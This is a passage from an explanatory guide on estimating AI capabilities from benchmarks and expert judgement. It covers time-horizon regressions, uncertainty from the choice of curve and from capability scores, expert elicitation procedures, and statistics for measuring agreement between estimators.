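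| | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Donahue, public scores | 16.4 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Anthropic's index, 25 evaluations | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Anthropic's index, 11 evaluations | 33.8 hours | 4.6 hours |
| METR's measurement | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) | 3.1 hours |

The measurement at 50% success cannot decide between the predictions, since METR's interval contains all of them. The consultant had expected this, because METR's longest task was 30 hours, and had proposed the 80% horizon as the fairer test. On that test Donahue's line was 13% too low, while the predictions from Anthropic's index were 77% and 48% too high. (Donahue also tried a curve in place of the line, with the same 14 models, and it gave 1.4 hours.)

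But METR had tested an early version of the model, from February or March, and both predictions used scores from the version that Anthropic announced in April. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some hacking tests. If the April version was also better at software, its horizon would be longer than the one METR measured, and Donahue's close prediction could turn out to be an underestimate. Naam's essay *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives a rule of thumb that about five ECI points double the 80% horizon. If points on Anthropic's index are worth about the same, a difference of only three or four points between the versions would explain the whole excess in the consultant's predictions. So the test should not be counted for or against either method.

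METR's November 2026 results weakly favour the lower figure. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish a task that takes a human a work week, and Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If the figure was 40 hours in early September, when OpenAI released Astra, it would have been about 16 hours in early April. However, "about a work week" is imprecise, METR had changed its tasks, and Anthropic believed that Mythos Preview was above the previous trend.

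### What a high R² leaves open

R² is the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for:

R² = 1 − (squared distances from the line) / (squared distances from the average)

A high R² is therefore easy to get when the models differ enormously. The horizons in Donahue's regression run from 20 minutes to 12 hours. Refitting the line to only the seven strongest models in his table lowers R² to 0.86, although the models are scattered around the line about as much as before (0.18 in log terms, compared with 0.17). The prediction becomes 20 hours, with a 95% range of 9 to 44 hours. An evaluator should look at the residual standard deviation, which is in the units of the estimate, before R².

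A high R² also doesn't show that a curve will give sensible estimates outside the data. Donahue fitted six types of curve to a larger set of 19 models. The cubic had the highest R², 0.978, but predicted 7.7 hours for Mythos Preview, which is less than METR had already measured for the weaker Opus 4.6. The quadratic predicted 27.1 hours, and the other four predicted between 10 and 17.

Leaving out one model at a time and predicting it from the rest is a better check. Donahue's line had a median error of only 9% on this test, but most of the models he left out had neighbours on both sides, so the test mostly measured how well the line fills gaps. Predicting the strongest model, Opus 4.6, is closer to the real problem. A line fitted to the other 13 models in his table gives it about 8.3 hours, while METR had measured 12. Donahue suggests that Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.6 specially for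 long autonomous work, and an overall score will not capture that kind of difference.

The measured horizons are uncertain too. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." If the same tasks produced all 14 measurements, an error in those tasks can shift every model together and still leave the points on a line, so a close fit is less reassuring than it looks.

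### When several curves fit

A prediction interval does not account for errors in the statistical model behind it. In March 2026 METR published a note on how its time horizon estimates change with the statistical model. It had just corrected a mistake in the fitting, a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

Results on tasks that take a few minutes can change an estimate about tasks that take half a day. In the note, METR took the results for Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The altered results are strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very short task. When the model does fail a few of them, the fit has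 to flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

Other reasonable choices also moved the estimates:

| Change to METR's analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Another plausible curve | up to 35% lower | up to 100% higher |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, similar for most others | mostly lower for recent models |
| Correcting for noise in human task times | perhaps 30% lower (0 to 60%) | perhaps 20% higher (0 to 50%) |

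METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these, often a factor of two in either direction, and most of the alternatives stay inside its published intervals. That is less reassuring about the point estimates, because most of the changes lower recent 50% horizons and so would not cancel out if METR made several of them at once. If Mythos Preview's measured 3.1 hours were sensitive enough for the possible doubling at 80% to apply, it could reach the consultant's 5.5 hours even if the versions did not differ.

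#### Curves that agree at one point

The logistic curve is used for convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and compares the logistic curve with exponential decay, in which each extra hour of work carries the same risk of failure. The AI models ranked almost identically under the two curves, and their horizons were similar in size.

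The exponential and logistic curves still differ away from the 50% point. If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, exponential decay gives it a chance of one half cubed, or 13%, of finishing a 48-hour task. A logistic curve through METR's figures for Mythos Preview, 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%, gives 28%. That difference would matter to a developer deciding whether a model can sustain a week of unsupervised hacking, and tests on shorter tasks are unlikely to show which curve is right.

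The curve also does not show why a model fails. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of tens of thousands of METR's runs, argues that a success curve is not enough to determine how the risk of failure changes during a task. The success rate may fall as tasks get longer because a model makes more mistakes as it goes on, or because a larger share of long tasks are ones it could never do. Repeated runs of the same task help separate these explanations, but only under further assumptions that are not verified by the data.

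#### What 80% success means

Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so "80% success on one-hour tasks" is ambiguous. It could mean the success rate on a one-hour task of average difficulty, or the success rate over all one-hour tasks. Suppose a model would succeed 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty, but half the tasks are easier, with a success rate of 98%, and half are harder by the same amount, with a success rate of 20%. The model's success rate over all the tasks is 59%, because the harder tasks lower it much more than the easier ones raise it.

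*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses METR's data to calculate the 80% horizon both for a task of average difficulty and over all tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the results were 21 minutes and less than one minute. For a later model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, they were about 110 minutes and about 5 minutes, while METR's own figure was 42 minutes.

The post originally presented this as evidence that METR's 80% horizons were ten times too long. METR's Thomas Kwa and Alex Barry replied that their curve already averages over tasks of each length, and the post's author conceded that he had misdescribed their method. For some tasks, METR only has a guess at how long people need, and Barry suggested that the reanalysis produced very short horizons because it treated errors in those guesses as real variation in difficulty. His own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about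 twice as long as METR's. The 5-minute figure therefore looks too low, but METR's estimate from almost the same data was still about eight times as long.

#### Extending the trend

The same post fitted four trends to the growth of ability over time: a straight line (which means exponential growth in horizons), an accelerating quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fitted past data about equally well. Three of them gave these dates for reaching a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years:

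| Trend | One month | 125 years | 95% range for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |

The curve that levels off almost never reached either length. A forecaster who used only the straight line would report a 95% range that excludes the central estimates from both the power law and the quadratic. Kwa pointed out that METR's data go back to 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit the earlier years badly, but refitting with the older data hardly changed the comparison.

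A forecast based on a trend can also go wrong quickly. Researchers measured models' time horizons without written reasoning and, using data up to April 2026, forecast a horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that in September 2026 the same group put Astra's horizon at about 15 to 40 minutes.

#### Letting the line bend

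METR and nearly everyone who extends its work assume that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead fitted a spline, a smooth curve that can bend but never turn downwards, to results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. For an AI model, a 30-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested their statistical models by predicting results on families of tasks left out of the fit, and did better than METR's approach on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from AI models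 with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new horizon estimates for some of these fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

They also found that repeated runs contain less information than METR's equation implies. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Running a model eight times on one task gives much less information than running it once on each of eight tasks.

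The flat stretch is now far behind the frontier, so it has little effect on estimates for current models. It still matters because a straight-line fit hid it, even in a range with plenty of data. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the same line, and a new flat or steep stretch there would affect every prediction of a long horizon from a capability score.

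#### Adding the uncertainty

An evaluator can include some of this in the range by fitting several reasonable curves. In the invented case above, the line gave 16 hours. Suppose that two other curves fit the 14 models equally well and give 10 and 27 hours. If all three are equally believable, and each has the same uncertainty as the line, the variances add, again in log hours:

total variance = average variance within each curve + variance between the curves' estimates

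The total is 0.098 + 0.164 = 0.262, which widens the 95% range from 8–32 hours to about 6–45. A curve that predicts left-out models better than the others should get more weight. If the data can't show which curve predicts better, the evaluator has to choose the weights by judgement and should say so. The calculation also leaves out any curves the evaluator didn't try.

### Uncertainty in the capability score

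The prediction interval also treats the new model's capability score as known exactly, but Epoch now publishes a range for it. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry introduced the Bayesian version of the ECI on 4 November 2026 to give the index better-justified uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between models. Each ECI now has a 90% credible interval, which contains the model's true score with 90% probability if the assumptions behind the fit are right.

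Epoch AI estimates how noisy each benchmark is and assumes that the noise shrinks near the ends of the scale:

standard deviation of a score = 2σ · √(p(1 − p))

where p is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's noise at p = 50%. It might seem to follow that a score of 95% is more informative than a score of 50%. But the S-curve flattens near the top faster than the noise shrinks. Take an invented benchmark with σ = 10 percentage points and a slope of 0.1. At 50%, the noise is 10 points, and each ECI point changes the score by 2.5 points, so the benchmark locates the model to within about 4 ECI points. At 95%, the noise is only 4.4 points, but each ECI point changes the score by less than half a point, and the uncertainty grows to about 9 ECI points.

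Most benchmarks are too easy for the strongest models. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it said that few benchmarks were hard enough to tightly calibrate the model's score on Anthropic's own index.

The scatter around the regression line already includes errors in the scores of earlier models, so an evaluator should add only the extra uncertainty of the new score. In the invented case, suppose the extra error is 2 ECI points and every five points doubles the horizon. The 95% range widens from 8–32 hours, based on the straight line alone, to about 6–40 hours.

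Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 set the scale, so their scores have zero-width intervals, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to them. GPT-5's zero-width interval does not mean that anyone knows its abilities perfectly. More importantly, a narrow interval around a model's overall score does not show whether the model is unusually good at coding.

### From benchmarks to real work

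The estimates so far predict scores on another benchmark. Decisions usually depend on AI capabilities that are less like the benchmarks, such as running a research project or helping a beginner in a laboratory. Estimates of these can be wrong by much more than any of the intervals above.

In the update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR found that time horizons were still growing exponentially on tasks a computer can check, but that models did much worse on work that needs judgement. The models failed to design useful evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that they were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. METR's September test of Claude Opus 5.5 had already included a set of conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). Developers can train a model by trial and error on tasks with a checkable result, which is harder to do when success is vague or slow to appear. If that explains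 the gap, a score built mostly from checkable tests will keep overestimating performance on work that needs judgement. However, two tasks are too few to show reliably how much to correct the score.

In Naam's comparison, time horizons derived from the ECI at 80% success were 33 to 41 times as long as those on real research work at OpenAI and Google. Even if experts are ten times as fast as the newcomers METR timed, the ECI-derived horizons would still be three or four times as long.

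Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts did. The 50% horizon, however, appears to have grown at close to the pace on METR's chart. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October the estimated success of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting an S-curve like METR's to each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The same curves give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October.

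This calculation is rough because two points determine such a curve exactly, leaving no data to check it against. Still, it suggests that both sides can be right, and that the agents became much more capable of long assignments without becoming much more dependable on short ones. OpenAI's researchers may also have started giving their agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hold the success rate down. Naam's factor of 33 is a useful warning, but dividing every benchmark horizon by it would be a mistake.

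In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. A randomized trial published in February 2026 tested whether AI models' strong results on biology benchmarks carry over to laboratory work. It gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that model the steps for producing a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

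Those percentages represent four and five people, respectively. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the trial could not rule out that AI roughly doubled the novices' chances. The AI group also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. But a prediction that expert-level answers would turn most novices into competent virologists would clearly have been wrong, at least for those models and users. The trial's results depended not only on the model's knowledge, which the written test measured, but also on what people asked it, whether they understood the answers and how steady their hands were.

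The models in the trial were more than a year old by late 2026, so the result sets no upper bound on how much newer models can help a novice. An evaluator would need similar trials of several generations of models to calculate a prediction interval for newer ones, and this trial provides only one data point.

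## Collecting independent estimates and measuring their agreement

A single estimate can be wrong in ways its prediction interval doesn't account for. A second estimate, made by other people from other evidence, can expose some of those errors. If nobody has measured a capability on more than one or two models, expert judgement may be the only estimate available. In both cases, the evaluator has to keep the estimators from influencing one another. Otherwise, five answers may contain little more information than one.

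### Getting separate answers

Expert elicitation is the use of structured procedures to obtain numerical estimates from experts. These procedures start by defining the quantity to be estimated, because experts' answers can be compared only if they answered the same question. "Can this model do a virologist's job?" is too vague, but a later test could settle "What share of these 40 troubleshooting problems will the model solve, with web access and one attempt at each?"

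The estimators need evidence, such as the model's scores on other tests and examples of its work. If everyone gets the same file, they all know the basics, but they also all receive any error in it. An evaluator who wants independent estimates can keep the shared file short and ask each person to add what they know.

Next, everyone gives a first answer in private, with a range. In a meeting, people shift their answers towards the first number they hear, and they rarely contradict their boss.

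Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Delphi, the best-known procedure, in the 1950s. A facilitator collects anonymous answers and reasons, sends everyone a summary, and asks them to answer again, usually for two or three rounds. The newer IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) puts an open discussion between two private rounds so that people can notice misread questions and share evidence. They don't have to reach a consensus, and the facilitator averages their second answers.

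IDEA asks for four numbers: the lowest plausible value L, the highest plausible value U, a best guess B, and the estimator's confidence C that the range contains the truth. People choose different levels of confidence, so the facilitator stretches or shrinks each range to a common level, often 80%:

lower end = B − (B − L) · 80/C

upper end = B + (U − B) · 80/C

Suppose an estimator puts a model's time horizon at 10 hours, with a range of 4 to 20 hours and 60% confidence. The rescaled range is 2 to 23 hours. If the estimator had been only 40% confident, the lower end would be −2 hours, which is impossible. For quantities such as time, the formulas work better when applied to the logarithms. With the original 60% confidence, this gives about 3 to 25 hours.

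The evaluator should also keep the first-round answers. They give a fairer measure of agreement, because people agree more after a discussion whether or not it brought them closer to the truth.

The evaluator also needs to record who used which data. The three predictions of Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon were 16.4, 40.3 and 33.8 hours, but the last two came from the same consultant. Treated as three separate estimates, they have a geometric mean of 28 hours and a typical spread of a factor of 1.6. With only the consultant's first figure, the mean is 26 hours and the spread is a factor of 1.9. Counting one person twice moves the average towards that person's estimates and makes the agreement look closer than it is. Donahue and the consultant were not fully independent either, because both fitted their lines to METR's horizons for earlier models.

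### Experts judging tests that nobody had run

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has asked computer scientists whether AI could answer test questions written for people. The experts judged this by reading the questions, without running any system.

The OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* compares two such panels, which both used the Survey of Adult Skills, a test of everyday reading and arithmetic. In 2016, 11 experts met for two days and answered Yes, Maybe or No to whether AI could answer each question. In 2021, a panel of 11, including six from the first, answered online on a five-point scale from 0% (sure that AI cannot do it) to 100% (sure that it can), and discussed the results for four hours. To compare the two years, the OECD counted 0% and 25% as No, and 75% and 100%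 as Yes. By majority vote, AI could answer 55% of the literacy questions in 2016 and 80% in 2021.

How much the 2021 panel agreed depends on the standard. The OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* gives the number of literacy questions, out of 57, that met each one:

| Standard of agreement | Questions |
|---|---|
| More than half of the definite answers | 54 |
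| Two-thirds of the definite answers | 48 |
| Two-thirds, with less weight on the 25% and 75% answers | 30 |

Requiring stronger agreement can also change the estimate. Of the 12 hardest questions, 10 had a simple majority verdict, and the verdict was that AI could answer seven of those 10 (70%). Only seven questions had a two-thirds majority, and the share rose to six out of seven (86%) because the stricter rule dropped two narrow No verdicts and one narrow Yes. An evaluator who reports only the questions with strong agreement is therefore estimating performance on a different set of questions.

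Counting only definite answers excludes many ratings. A fifth of the literacy ratings were Maybe or Don't know, ranging from 8% on the easiest questions to 23% on the hardest. In both years, about 40% of the questions received at least three such answers. If five experts say Yes, one says No and five say Maybe, the OECD's method gives 83% agreement, though fewer than half of the panel said Yes.

The average majority on a literacy question was 78% in 2021 and 75% in 2016. About a fifth of the answers were missing, so roughly nine experts gave a definite answer to a typical question. If nine people answered by tossing coins, the average majority would be 64%. The panels' majorities were only 11 to 14 percentage points above that.

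#### Disagreement about the question

Much of the disagreement was about what the experts were supposed to judge. The OECD told them to imagine adapting existing techniques for up to a year at a cost of up to $1 million. The panel split almost evenly on a question that required readers to find two countries on a bar chart. The experts generally agreed that charts were hard for AI. The optimists thought a system could learn to read this kind of chart from enough examples, while the pessimists had in mind a general system that could read any chart, which did not exist.

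On numeracy this produced an absurd result. After the first 11 experts disagreed, the OECD added four specialists in mathematical reasoning, and the combined panel rated AI 14 percentage points *lower* than the 2016 panel had. The six experts who served both times show part of the reason. These are the shares of numeracy questions that each thought AI could answer:

| Expert | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
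| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |
| Art Graesser | 21% | 59% |
| Ken Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |

Rus explained that in 2021 he had assumed a more general system. He had therefore answered a different question the second time, so his answer is almost no evidence about progress. The average of the other five experts rises from 56% to 80%. With him included, it rises from 58% to 67%, which was not statistically significant. The OECD learned of the misunderstanding only because the experts explained their answers. Having experts answer privately, then discuss their answers before answering again, is meant to catch this sort of misunderstanding.

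Majority voting made the swings larger. When the same six experts judged whether AI could answer the fairly hard Level 3 numeracy questions, the share with a majority saying yes rose from 54% to 93%. A few people changing their minds can flip many narrow votes, so the average rating is worth publishing alongside the majority verdict.

#### Later tests of real models

A third OECD study, described in *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, asked experts about science questions from PISA, an international test for 15-year-olds. The OECD later ran models on PISA, and *Putting AI to the test* reports that two versions of OpenAI's GPT beat the average student in reading. Mathematics was harder at first. Schleicher's *ChatGPT and PISA* reports that ChatGPT could answer 28% of a set of PISA mathematics tasks in March 2022. ChatGPT came out eight months after that, so either the date is wrong or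 the model was a predecessor.

The reading result fits the 2021 panel's view that AI could read about as well as a fairly proficient adult, but it does not test that view, because the questions were different and OpenAI released ChatGPT after the panel had met. The low mathematics score does not refute the numeracy panel either, because the experts had imagined a system with up to a year of special preparation. A proper check of their estimates would have required someone to spend $1 million adapting 2021 techniques to the test. An evaluator who wants a checkable estimate should ask about a system that somebody will eventually run.

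### Task lengths that nobody has timed

METR's time horizons also depend on human judgement, though less visibly, because METR estimated how long people need for some tasks without timing anyone. Cotra points out that these estimates are more common for the long tasks, which matter most for the horizons of the strongest models.

Guessed and timed task lengths may differ systematically. METR averages its timed lengths over successful attempts. People who would have needed the longest are probably the most likely to give up, so timed runs may make a hard task look shorter than it is for a typical professional. Guesses avoid this bias, but people who guess how long a project takes tend to forget the debugging. Both biases make tasks look too short, and either could be larger, so guesses could be longer or shorter than timed runs would be.

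*WeirdML Time Horizons* went further and used only guesses. It applied METR's approach to a set of machine-learning tasks, using a language model's estimates of how long each task would take a human. A single curve fitted the results well from June 2023 to February 2026. The curve would have fitted equally well if every guess had been twice as long, so the good fit is not evidence that the times are right.

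Comparing the two sets of horizons also cannot show whether a language model guesses well, because they assume different workers. METR timed professionals with about five years' experience, who had the same tools as the AI agents. Those working on the research-engineering tasks in RE-Bench could also use language models. The WeirdML estimates are for a typical AI researcher with no AI help. AI help makes people faster, which shortens the times METR records and lowers the same model's horizon.

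A better test is to have the estimators guess the lengths of tasks that people have already been timed on, without seeing the times. Suppose the guesses for five such tasks are 1.5, 0.8, 2.0, 1.2 and 1.9 times the timed lengths. The guesses are then about 40% too long on average, with a typical scatter of a factor of 1.45 around that average. The evaluator could divide all the guessed lengths by 1.4, which removes the shared error but leaves the scatter. If people have been timed only on tasks of up to eight hours, the same correction may not hold for 30-hour tasks.

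### Language models as estimators

Language models can also make estimates, and far more of them than an expert panel has time for. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 written descriptions of tests that other researchers had given to GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Their data set, EVALCAST (originally PRECOG), leaves out each benchmark's name and results. They then asked language models to predict the published score on a scale from 0 to 100.

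GPT-5's predictions were off by 14.7 points on average for results from 2023 and 2024, and by 14.8 for results from 2025. Guessing the average score every time would have been off by 21.4 and 23.0 points, respectively. GPT-5's real advantage is slightly larger, since a forecaster would not know the average in advance.

Seven doctoral students in language technology and machine learning also tried, making 20 predictions each. Their average error was 19.6 points, only about two points better than guessing the average for those items, and GPT-5 did better on the same items. With only seven students, this is weak evidence that GPT-5 beats experts in general, but it does suggest that the task is hard even for people who know the field. In *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020), regression models that predicted the results of new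 experiments from the experimental settings also did better than human experts.

An error of 15 points is large. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos used half of a model's other scores, their median error was under 5 points, so a few real measurements improve predictions much more than a good description does. GPT-5 was more useful for ranking. Given two subsets of the same benchmark, it picked the harder one much more often than chance, especially when the subsets' real scores were far apart.

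GPT-5's stated confidence also gave some indication of which predictions were likely to be right. Park and colleagues used GPT-5 with web search to predict 79 results from newly released papers. The average error was 14.1 points overall and 9.3 points for the 23 predictions with stated confidence above 50%. The stated confidence is therefore useful for sorting predictions, though these results do not show that the percentages are calibrated.

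The experiment also shows why the record of data must include what estimators look up. Park and colleagues first let GPT-5 use its ordinary web search on the main data set and found that it could identify about 70% of the papers containing the answers. They then replaced the search with one that excluded those papers. A human panel with web access can find answers in the same way, as can several people who all read the same blog post.

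### Choosing a measure of agreement

Percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two estimators give the same answer, is the easiest measure to understand. It can also mislead badly when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters judge whether a model can do each of 100 dangerous tasks:

| | B says "can" | B says "cannot" |
|---|---|---|
| **A says "can"** | 0 | 5 |
| **A says "cannot"** | 5 | 90 |

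They agree on 90% of the tasks, but there isn't a single task that both think the model can do. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that would arise by chance if each rater gave the same number of each answer but assigned them at random:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Each rater says "cannot" 95% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05, which means the raters agree slightly less often than they would by chance.

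If the same raters had both said "can" on 45 tasks, both said "cannot" on 45, and disagreed on the other 10, with each saying "can" on five of them, they would again have agreed on 90% of the tasks. But chance agreement would be 50%, and kappa would be 0.80.

Some statisticians think that kappa is too harsh when one answer dominates, since careful raters who agree on 90 easy cases get no credit for them. Gwet's AC1, an alternative that allows for this, gives 0.89 for the first table. So the same data yield 90%, −0.05 or 0.89. The evaluator can get past this by asking which answer matters. Specific agreement on "can" is

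2 × (tasks that both call "can") / (A's "can" answers + B's "can" answers)

which is 0 here, while specific agreement on "cannot" is 95%. For a decision about safeguards, the 0 is the figure to report. The raters are useful for setting aside harmless cases and useless for finding the dangerous ones.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters and unordered labels. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and also accepts grades, numbers and missing answers:

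α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

With grades from 0 to 3, the evaluator can set Krippendorff's alpha to count a difference of three grades more heavily than a difference of one. Krippendorff regarded 0.667 as the lowest alpha that supports even tentative conclusions. Alpha ignores any item that only one rater answered, so it can be high even if the raters disagree about which items they can judge.

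For numbers, such as the horizons of many models, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between models / (variance between models + variance between estimators)

Here the second variance is between the answers for the same model. Like R², the intraclass correlation depends on how much the models differ. Suppose estimators typically differ by a factor of 1.5 on the same model. If the models typically differ by a factor of seven, the correlation is 0.96. If they are all at the frontier and typically differ by a factor of only 1.4, it is 0.41, even though the estimators differ as much as before.

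The intraclass correlation is useless when there is only one model, because there is no variance between models. The evaluator can instead report the spread of the estimates. For time horizons, the evaluator should measure the spread on a logarithmic scale, where 1 hour and 2 hours are as far apart as 10 hours and 20 hours. This means taking the standard deviation of the logarithms and exponentiating it to get a factor, as in the Mythos Preview example.

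| Estimates | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| "Can" or "cannot", two raters | Kappa, with specific agreement on the answer that matters |
| Grades, several raters, some gaps | Krippendorff's alpha, with the share of gaps |
| Numbers for many models | Intraclass correlation, with the typical difference between estimators |
| Numbers for one model | Spread as a factor |

It helps to publish the raw answers whichever measure is used, because readers can then calculate the others.

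### When the evidence changes

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement both when only the judges changed and when the evidence changed too. The system, released in October 2026, grades the software around an AI agent on its safeguards, such as whether a person has to approve risky actions. It doesn't measure capability, but its grading is structured like an expert panel. Three language models read a file of the agent's code and documentation and rate 40 properties from 0 to 3. Fixed rules then turn the ratings into a level from 0 to 7 "stripes".

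Naik and colleagues graded 30 public agents and then repeated the exercise with new panels:

| | Same file, new panel | New panel and, for most agents, a new file |
|---|---|---|
| Final levels that matched | 27 of 30 | 11 of 22 |
| Kappa for the levels | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Alpha for the individual ratings | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The levels were largely repeatable with the same file. With a different file, they agreed hardly better than chance, although alpha for the individual ratings barely fell. Missing answers explain the difference. Judges are supposed to abstain if the relevant code could be in a part they haven't seen, and alpha excludes every property that either panel did not rate. The rules for assigning levels still count those properties, so a single unrated safeguard can keep an agent at a lower level. When Naik and colleagues counted "not rated" as an answer, alpha was 0.80 with the same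 file and 0.63 with a new one.

The comparison is not a clean experiment, because the 22 agents are only some of the 30 and the software that prepared the files had also changed. A smaller test on nine agents points the same way. Naik and colleagues rebuilt each file so that code with names suggesting a safeguard came first. This changed 23 of 54 safety ratings, compared with six when a new panel read the old files, although none of the final levels changed. For this method, what the judges were shown affected the ratings more than using a new panel did.

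Agreement also varied widely between properties. Alpha was only 0.22 on whether the software reports its failures properly, and 0.50 on whether someone else could run the agent. The 0.50 is low mostly because the judges rarely varied their grades on that property, giving the same one in 74 of 80 ratings. Specific agreement distinguishes the two cases, since no agent fell short on whether someone else could run it, while specific agreement that an agent fell short on failure reporting was just 0.25.

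Naik and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in the method's validation. Nearly all the judges in the main panel were copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so they probably share mistakes, and no human graded the agents for comparison. An automatic check found 99% of the judges' quotations in the files, but nobody has checked whether the quotations support the ratings. The method's developers chose its thresholds themselves, without a Delphi panel or similar process, and revised the rules after seeing the results. The revised rules put nine agents at zero stripes, up from none, in every case because evidence was missing rather than because the judges had found a basic failure. Naik and colleagues propose a further study with human experts, models from at least two companies and a fresh sample of agents. Until someone does that study, they say, there is no support for the claim that an agent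 with more stripes will fail less often.

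## What agreement proves when estimators share errors

The *AgentStripes* judges mostly agreed when they read the same file, but nearly all of them were copies of one language model. Their agreement is very good evidence if they almost never make the same mistake, and weaker evidence the more often they do.

Suppose three assessors judge whether a model can do a task. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three will be right in 51.2% of cases (0.8³) and all three wrong in 0.8% (0.2³). They therefore agree in 52% of cases, and when they do, they are right 98% of the time (51.2 out of 52.0). The evaluator gets a verdict much more reliable than any one assessor's on about half the tasks, without knowing any of the correct answers.

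### The jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved his jury theorem, which applies to larger groups voting on a question with two possible answers. It assumes that all members have the same chance of being right, and that whether one is right has no bearing on whether the others are. If that chance is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

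| Each member is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 9 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 90% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 60% of the time | 65% | 73% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 27% | 2% |

In the bottom row, the members are more often wrong than right, so by the same theorem, adding more of them makes the verdict less likely to be correct.

These figures are the chances that a majority will be right before anyone has voted. An evaluator who already has the votes needs Bayes' rule, which starts from the odds that the model can do the task and multiplies them by one factor for each vote. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) uses this rule, in logarithms, to combine the votes of several judges. The factors are:

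- for a "can" vote, (chance of saying "can" if the model can) / (chance of saying "can" if it can't)
- for a "cannot" vote, (chance of saying "cannot" if the model can) / (chance of saying "cannot" if it can't)

If each assessor is right 80% of the time, whether or not a model has the capability, each "can" multiplies the odds that it does by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Three of them turn even odds into 64 to 1, which is the 98% above. But if only one model in 20 has the capability, the odds start at 1 to 19 and end at about 3.4 to 1, or 77%. A unanimous "can" would then be wrong almost a quarter of the time, even with independent errors.

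The two kinds of vote can also carry very different weight. Three cautious assessors might each say "can" for 95% of the tasks the model can do and 40% of the tasks it can't. A unanimous "can" would move even odds to only 13 to 1 in favor of the capability. A unanimous "cannot" would move them to about 1,700 to 1 against it, because these assessors rarely miss a real capability. A developer who wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability would prefer this panel, provided its members make their mistakes independently.

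An evaluator with votes like these can weight them and keep every task. Requiring unanimity is unnecessary and wasteful. The three 80% assessors agree on 52% of tasks, and if the evaluator keeps only the tasks on which they agree for each of ten models, about one task in 700 remains. *CalibratedRubric* points out that such a rule discards informative and uninformative items at the same rate.

### When the assessors follow the same source

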